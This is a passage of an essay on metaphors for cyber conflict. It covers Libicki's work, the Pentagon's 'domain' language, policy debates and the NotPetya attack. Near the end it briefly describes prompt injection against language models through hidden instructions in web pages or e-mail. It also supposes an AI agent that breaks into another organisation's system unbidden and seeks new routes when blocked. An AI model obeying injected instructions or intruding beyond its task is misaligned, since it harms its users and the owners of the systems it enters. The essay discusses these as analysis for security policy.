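The outline leaves many practical questions open. Sensors at the edge of a network might miss most attacks that use unknown flaws, while sensors deeper inside would see only attacks that had already got through. Attackers might feed the system false signals. Libicki also asks how to protect personal information, and how to keep security companies cooperative and profitable.

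### Judging messages by their meaning

Any system for sharing the characteristics of known attack tools has to decide what to look for, and attackers can alter some tools more easily than others. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998) raised a more basic version of this problem in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*. They argued that no pattern in the code can define a virus, because some viruses rewrite themselves with each infection. They defined a virus by its behavior instead: an infected program behaves like the original on most inputs, behaves differently on some, and sometimes infects other programs when it runs.

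Even a program's behaviour may not show whether it is harmful. A programmer who replaces system files as part of the job can look technically identical to a vandal. Thimbleby and colleagues concluded that biological metaphors were inadequate but could still inspire ideas, "both good and bad".

Libicki reached a related conclusion in 1997 by comparing computers with people. He later divided cyberspace into three layers: the physical machines, a syntactic layer of software and protocols, and a semantic layer of information and ideas. At the syntactic layer, a computer processes code and formatted commands without understanding their meaning. Until shortly before 1997, opening an e-mail could not disable a computer. Then word processors began to accept macros, small programs embedded in a document that a computer could run when it opened the document.

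People are far more complex than computers and constantly exchange messages, yet Libicki observed that few combinations of words will make a rational person seize up, repeat the same thought endlessly or flood friends with pointless messages. He attributed this to people taking in messages at the semantic level, which means they work out what a message means and reject harmful nonsense before acting on it. He therefore argued that computers could not keep becoming more powerful and remain safe unless they could also understand what they received.

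Libicki conceded that harmful ideas do spread among people, as the zoologist Richard Dawkins's term "meme" suggests, and he thought that "information warfare" was itself such an idea. Education in logic, rhetoric and the careful use of language gives people some protection. Thimbleby and colleagues supply examples that are closer to computing. People passed on e-mail scares to friends they wanted to warn. One program did no direct damage but displayed a false warning that a serious hardware fault required users to switch off. The warning worked because users understood it, and those who obeyed lost their unsaved work.

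Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, come much closer than the computers of 1997 to handling messages by meaning, but they are vulnerable to similar deception. Someone can hide an instruction in a web page or e-mail, and a model that reads the text for its user may follow it. A 1997 word processor would only have displayed the instruction. Libicki's argument therefore requires a computer that can judge whose instructions to follow as well as interpret language.

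Libicki saw part of this difficulty. He wrote that machines would need shared norms of meaning, intention, context and behaviour, and that agreeing on them would be hard both socially and technically. Without them, defenders would have to rely on firewalls, compartments and general suspicion. He thought these measures could probably reduce the risk of information warfare, as people then knew it, to negligible levels, but would hinder science, which depends on sharing. Physicists had wanted the World Wide Web so that they could share information.

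Someone also has to decide which messages are harmful. Libicki counts false and self-serving information as pollution, and a government could use the same word for criticism. Betz and Stevens say China's national firewall is designed less to protect computers from attack than to slow the arrival of ideas that might weaken the population's consent to its rulers.

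## How policy, research and events tested the metaphors from 1998 to 2026

Libicki wrote about the war metaphor again in two books and an article over the next twenty years. He still doubted that ideas from other kinds of war would work on computer networks, but he came to accept more of the military's vocabulary. In 2017 he revised one of his main conclusions from 1995.

### Libicki's later work

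In *Conquest in Cyberspace* (2007), Libicki accepted that cyberspace had joined air and outer space as a medium of conflict, but wrote that there was little evidence of significant conflict there, perhaps because recent US opponents in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq had few networks worth attacking. He expected the risk to grow as countries depended more on computers.

Libicki chose "in" for the title of *Conquest in Cyberspace* because he thought nobody could conquer cyberspace. The Earth has only one belt of geosynchronous orbits, so a country with enough hunter-killer satellites could keep others out of space, but someone who loses a network can build another. Conquest also meant something different at each of his three layers, and success at one did not guarantee success at the next. An attacker might control the equipment, know the software's rules well enough to make machines act against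 their owners' instructions, or persuade people to believe a false account of events.

The book's main new idea was "friendly conquest", in which the owner of an attractive information system lets others use it and gains influence over them as they gradually come to depend on it. Libicki thought this might matter more than hacking. In 1997 he had worried that firewalls and suspicion would hinder science, and he now argued that fear of hackers could lead a government to close the systems that gave it influence.

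In 2009 RAND published Libicki's *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a study for the Air Force of what the phrase "fly and fight in cyberspace" meant. In it he examines deterrence, which the 1997 article had only mentioned. He asks whether the victim can identify the attacker, whether it can threaten something the attacker values, and whether it can do so repeatedly, since a technique may stop working once the other side has seen it. He also asks what happens if the attacker has little worth hitting. Libicki concluded that attempts to transfer policies from other forms of warfare would fail and hinder planning. He advised the Air Force to put defence first and to give computer attacks a niche role in support of combat, though he thought an offensive capability was cheap enough to be worth having.

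Richard Bejtlich, who had led intrusion detection at the Air Force's computer emergency response team, thought this advice was dangerous. In TaoSecurity's *Review of Martin Libicki's Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, he argued that Libicki lacked practical experience of security and that Air Force leaders might not notice. He first challenged "no forced entry", which Libicki had extended to say that organisations are vulnerable more or less to the extent that they want to be. Bejtlich asked whether the same was true of a building when a soldier destroys its door with a rocket. The example does not quite answer Libicki, because a rocket makes its own hole, while a hacker has to find an existing one. Bejtlich then objected, more convincingly, that usually only the vendor can fix a flaw in a commercial product.

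Bejtlich also thought Libicki was too optimistic about recovery. Libicki had written that administrators could set systems straight "painlessly" after an attack, and that armed forces had little need to connect their systems to the public. Bejtlich replied that contractors design, build and run important military systems, and that the armed forces rely on civilian electricity. Libicki considered the core of a network harder to compromise repeatedly than the machines at its edge. Bejtlich wrote that the protocol that directs traffic between the Internet's networks was at constant risk of disruption. He added that critical systems are often old, poorly maintained and difficult to take out of service for repairs.

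Bejtlich wanted the Air Force to disrupt its adversaries' hacking as well as defend against it. He argued that the best defence is a good offence, and said history had shown this in every theatre of war. Libicki had questioned this kind of inference from older wars. Bejtlich's technical objections do not depend on that inference, and they show that Libicki had underestimated how hard defence would be.

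Libicki (2017), in *The Convergence of Information Warfare*, reconsidered his view that information warfare was a collection of separate activities. He thought the view had been correct in the 1990s, when jamming radar, spreading propaganda and breaking into computers required different equipment and training. By 2017 all of them could start with breaking into a computer. An intruder could steal personal records and use them to write propaganda aimed at one person, or take over a device that transmits radio signals and use it for jamming. Russia was already combining these methods in Ukraine, where it had attacked the power grid, jammed communications and spread propaganda.

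Libicki wrote that these activities had unpredictable effects and rarely killed anyone, that it was hard to establish who was behind them and why, and that the people carrying them out were hard to put out of action. After almost a quarter of a century of alarm, he wrote, no cyberattack had hurt anyone. He knew of only two that had caused serious physical destruction: Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, and an attack on a German blast furnace. Indications and warning were still of little use, because few of the steps an attacker must take before an attack have to happen at a predictable time.

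Because of these features, Libicki thought governments should respond as they do to crime, mainly by changing the conditions that make it easy. He proposed setting security standards, isolating the electricity grid's controls, and making the sharing of information about attacks as mandatory as accident investigations. These proposals gave government a larger role than he had thought possible in 1997, when he argued that the United States could not regulate the security of private systems.

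### How cyberspace became a military domain

The American armed forces treated cyberspace as a place rather than adopting disease or crime as their main comparison. Jordan Branch traced how this happened in *What's in a Name?* (2020), using a large sample of public and declassified military documents, from memos to formal doctrine. Branch identified the dominant term in each period without counting words, then examined the surrounding text to see what comparison the term implied.

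The study distinguishes stated analogies from "foundational metaphors", which are built into the name of a thing. An official who warns of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" is openly making a comparison, which listeners can dispute. An official who talks about operating "in cyberspace" is also comparing computer networks to a physical space, but few people notice, and opponents repeat the comparison by using the word in their replies.

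In the mid-1990s the Pentagon mostly wrote about information warfare. In 2000 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described information as a domain of operations, like land, sea, air and space. By 2004 they were calling cyberspace a domain, and in 2008 the deputy defence secretary made this official. The Pentagon still argued for the idea in its 2011 strategy but took it for granted by 2015. Other geographical terms were used alongside "domain", including "terrain", "high ground" and "ungoverned frontier".

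Branch argues that this language strengthened the military's claim against civilian agencies. In 2010 the deputy defence secretary wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the Pentagon had recognised cyberspace as a new domain of warfare. Officials elsewhere protested immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security replied that cyberspace was "fundamentally a civilian space". This reply was weak once people accepted the comparison with the sea and the air, because armed forces operate in those civilian spaces too.

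The same language affected a dispute within the Pentagon. The Air Force had proposed its own cyber command, arguing that its mission was to fight in air, space and cyberspace. But if cyberspace was a separate domain, it made little sense to give it to the service responsible for the air. The plan failed in 2008, and in 2009 the Pentagon created US Cyber Command, which serves all the armed forces.

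In 2019 the head of Cyber Command, Paul Nakasone, defended operations outside American networks by pointing out that naval forces do not defend the country by staying in port. But a warship can patrol waters that belong to no state, whereas an operator who enters a foreign network is using someone else's property. As Betz and Stevens had noted, some person, company or country owns every part of cyberspace's hardware.

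Branch also compared the Pentagon with the Department of Homeland Security, which spoke of "critical infrastructure", a term the 1997 presidential commission had made prominent. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, Homeland Security concentrated on protecting election systems. The Pentagon's Cyber Command reportedly cut off a Russian organisation's Internet access on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. Branch suggested that each department might have acted differently if it had used the other's language.

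This comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of each organisation's mission. Homeland Security would probably have protected election systems whatever it called them, and Cyber Command had the staff and authority to act abroad. Branch acknowledges other causes and argues only that the language made some outcomes more likely. The documents support this claim by showing that officials used the domain metaphor to argue for the new command, but they cannot show that the officials would have failed without it.

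### Three attempts to sort the analogies

While the Pentagon was settling on "domain", researchers were collecting and comparing alternatives. *Metaphors for Cyber Security* (Karas, Moore and Parrott, 2008) describes a workshop held in May 2008 by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants discussed four invented incidents, listed as many metaphors as they could and developed three ideas for improving security.

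In one hypothetical incident, air traffic control around New York fails, hundreds of people die, and investigators trace the attack to computers in three countries. The organisers called this the "attribution problem". Karas and colleagues observe that the name directs attention towards finding and punishing the attackers, and some participants asked whether the money would be better spent on securing important systems. The name had affected the choice of remedy much as Libicki feared the word "attack" would.

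One of the three ideas came from biodiversity. If computers differed more from one another, a single flaw would disable fewer of them. Libicki had seen the variety of existing systems as an obstacle to attackers, and the workshop participants proposed increasing it deliberately. Karas and colleagues recognised that this would be expensive, because uniform systems are cheaper to produce and maintain. The other two ideas were to give suppliers and users stronger incentives to behave securely and to manage computer security like public health. The workshop did not test whether the three ideas would work. Karas and colleagues concluded that people cannot avoid metaphors and can benefit from trying unfamiliar ones.

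Betz and Stevens were more interested in where analogies fail. They used Libicki's three layers to examine spatial and biological comparisons and concluded that both were useful within limits. For example, comparing cyberspace to the sea helped a trading nation such as Britain explain why secure networks mattered to its economy, but calling it a global commons ignored who owned the hardware. They were more worried about the military language in both kinds of comparison, which they thought encouraged groupthink and left less room for solving problems together.

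Cyber Command's own project began in 2012. *Cyber Analogies* (Goldman and Arquilla, 2014) collected essays to help busy senior officials, including those with little technical background, understand the subject. Most of the essays drew on history, especially military history. James Wirtz argued that the attack on Pearl Harbor did not come out of nowhere, because relations between Japan and the United States had been deteriorating for some time. A weaker country might likewise use a computer attack during a crisis to keep American forces out of action while it seized what it wanted. This resembles Libicki's example of an attack on a commercial port.

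Other essays cast doubt on attacks against whole societies. Gregory Rattray found that bombing an enemy's homeland had mostly achieved less than its planners hoped, while aircraft supporting armies and fleets had transformed battle. Nicholas Lambert described how Britain used its control of trade and finance to try to wreck Germany's economy in 1914, then stopped within weeks because the damage to neutral countries and to Britain was too great.

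Goldman and Arquilla called historical analogy essential to learning but warned against using any example in isolation. In the last chapter of their book, Robert Axelrod listed 35 analogies, including insurance, herd immunity and the German glider troops who landed on a Belgian fort built to resist heavy attack from a distance. Such a long list makes it harder for one comparison to dominate but easier for officials to find one that supports what they already want to do. A later collection, *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017), covers 14 analogies, including drones and precision-guided munitions.

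### NotPetya

In June 2017, a few months after Libicki's article appeared, attackers hid destructive code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The code, known as NotPetya, spread by itself and made files unreadable. It reached companies far outside Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* magazine an estimate that the damage exceeded $10 billion.

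NotPetya showed that Berkowitz was right that thefts and teenage break-ins were a poor guide to what a state could do. Libicki's doubts about a national collapse held up better. The damage was about 1/8,000 of world economic output that year, the companies rebuilt their systems, and Ukraine did not give in.

His argument about variety held up less well. Companies in very different industries used the same Windows operating system, so the same code could damage all of them. Neglect alone does not explain the damage, because the code first arrived in a software update that customers had good reason to install. Microsoft had already released a fix for the Windows flaw that helped NotPetya to spread, but the code also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter computers that had the fix. The attack supports Bejtlich's point that owners depend on their suppliers.

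NotPetya spread like a disease, reaching companies that the attackers may never have considered, but it came from a military organisation. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers for the damage, and several refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike action. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled against those insurers, holding that the exclusion required military action. American prosecutors had already charged six Russian military intelligence officers with crimes in 2020, which was in keeping with Libicki's advice.

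### AI attackers and unexplained failures

Libicki's argument about variety also assumed that learning to break into each system takes scarce skill. AI that can find and exploit flaws by itself would weaken this assumption, because it could study each system separately.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a system could break into a typical company network for $200. An attacker could then try 1,000 networks for $200,000, however much they differed, so variety would offer much less protection. Berkowitz, by contrast, expected a military team to spend weeks or months studying its targets.

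Libicki's other doubts would remain even if break-ins became easy. To cripple a country, an attacker would still have to trigger many faults at once and keep systems down while administrators worked to repair them. System owners can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

An attack can also be hard to tell from an accident. In another of the Sandia workshop's invented incidents, an oil company's submersible fails deep in the ocean because its parts do not match the design. Investigators find errors in the design software and the test equipment, but nothing in the scenario establishes whether someone planted them. Karas and colleagues took this as a sign that reliability and security are not clearly separate.

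Libicki noted in 2017 that victims often take months or years to discover an intrusion, and that the discovery may not reveal whether the intruder meant to spy or to cause damage. Engineers can still start restoring services before anyone knows what the intruder intended.

An intrusion might even have no hostile person behind it. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, entered another organisation's system though nobody had told it to. "War" would describe this poorly, because there would be no enemy government to deter or punish. The agent's operator would be much like the owners of infected computers in Libicki's 1997 scenario, who cause harm without meaning to. But unlike pollution, an agent could look for another way in when a defender blocked the first.
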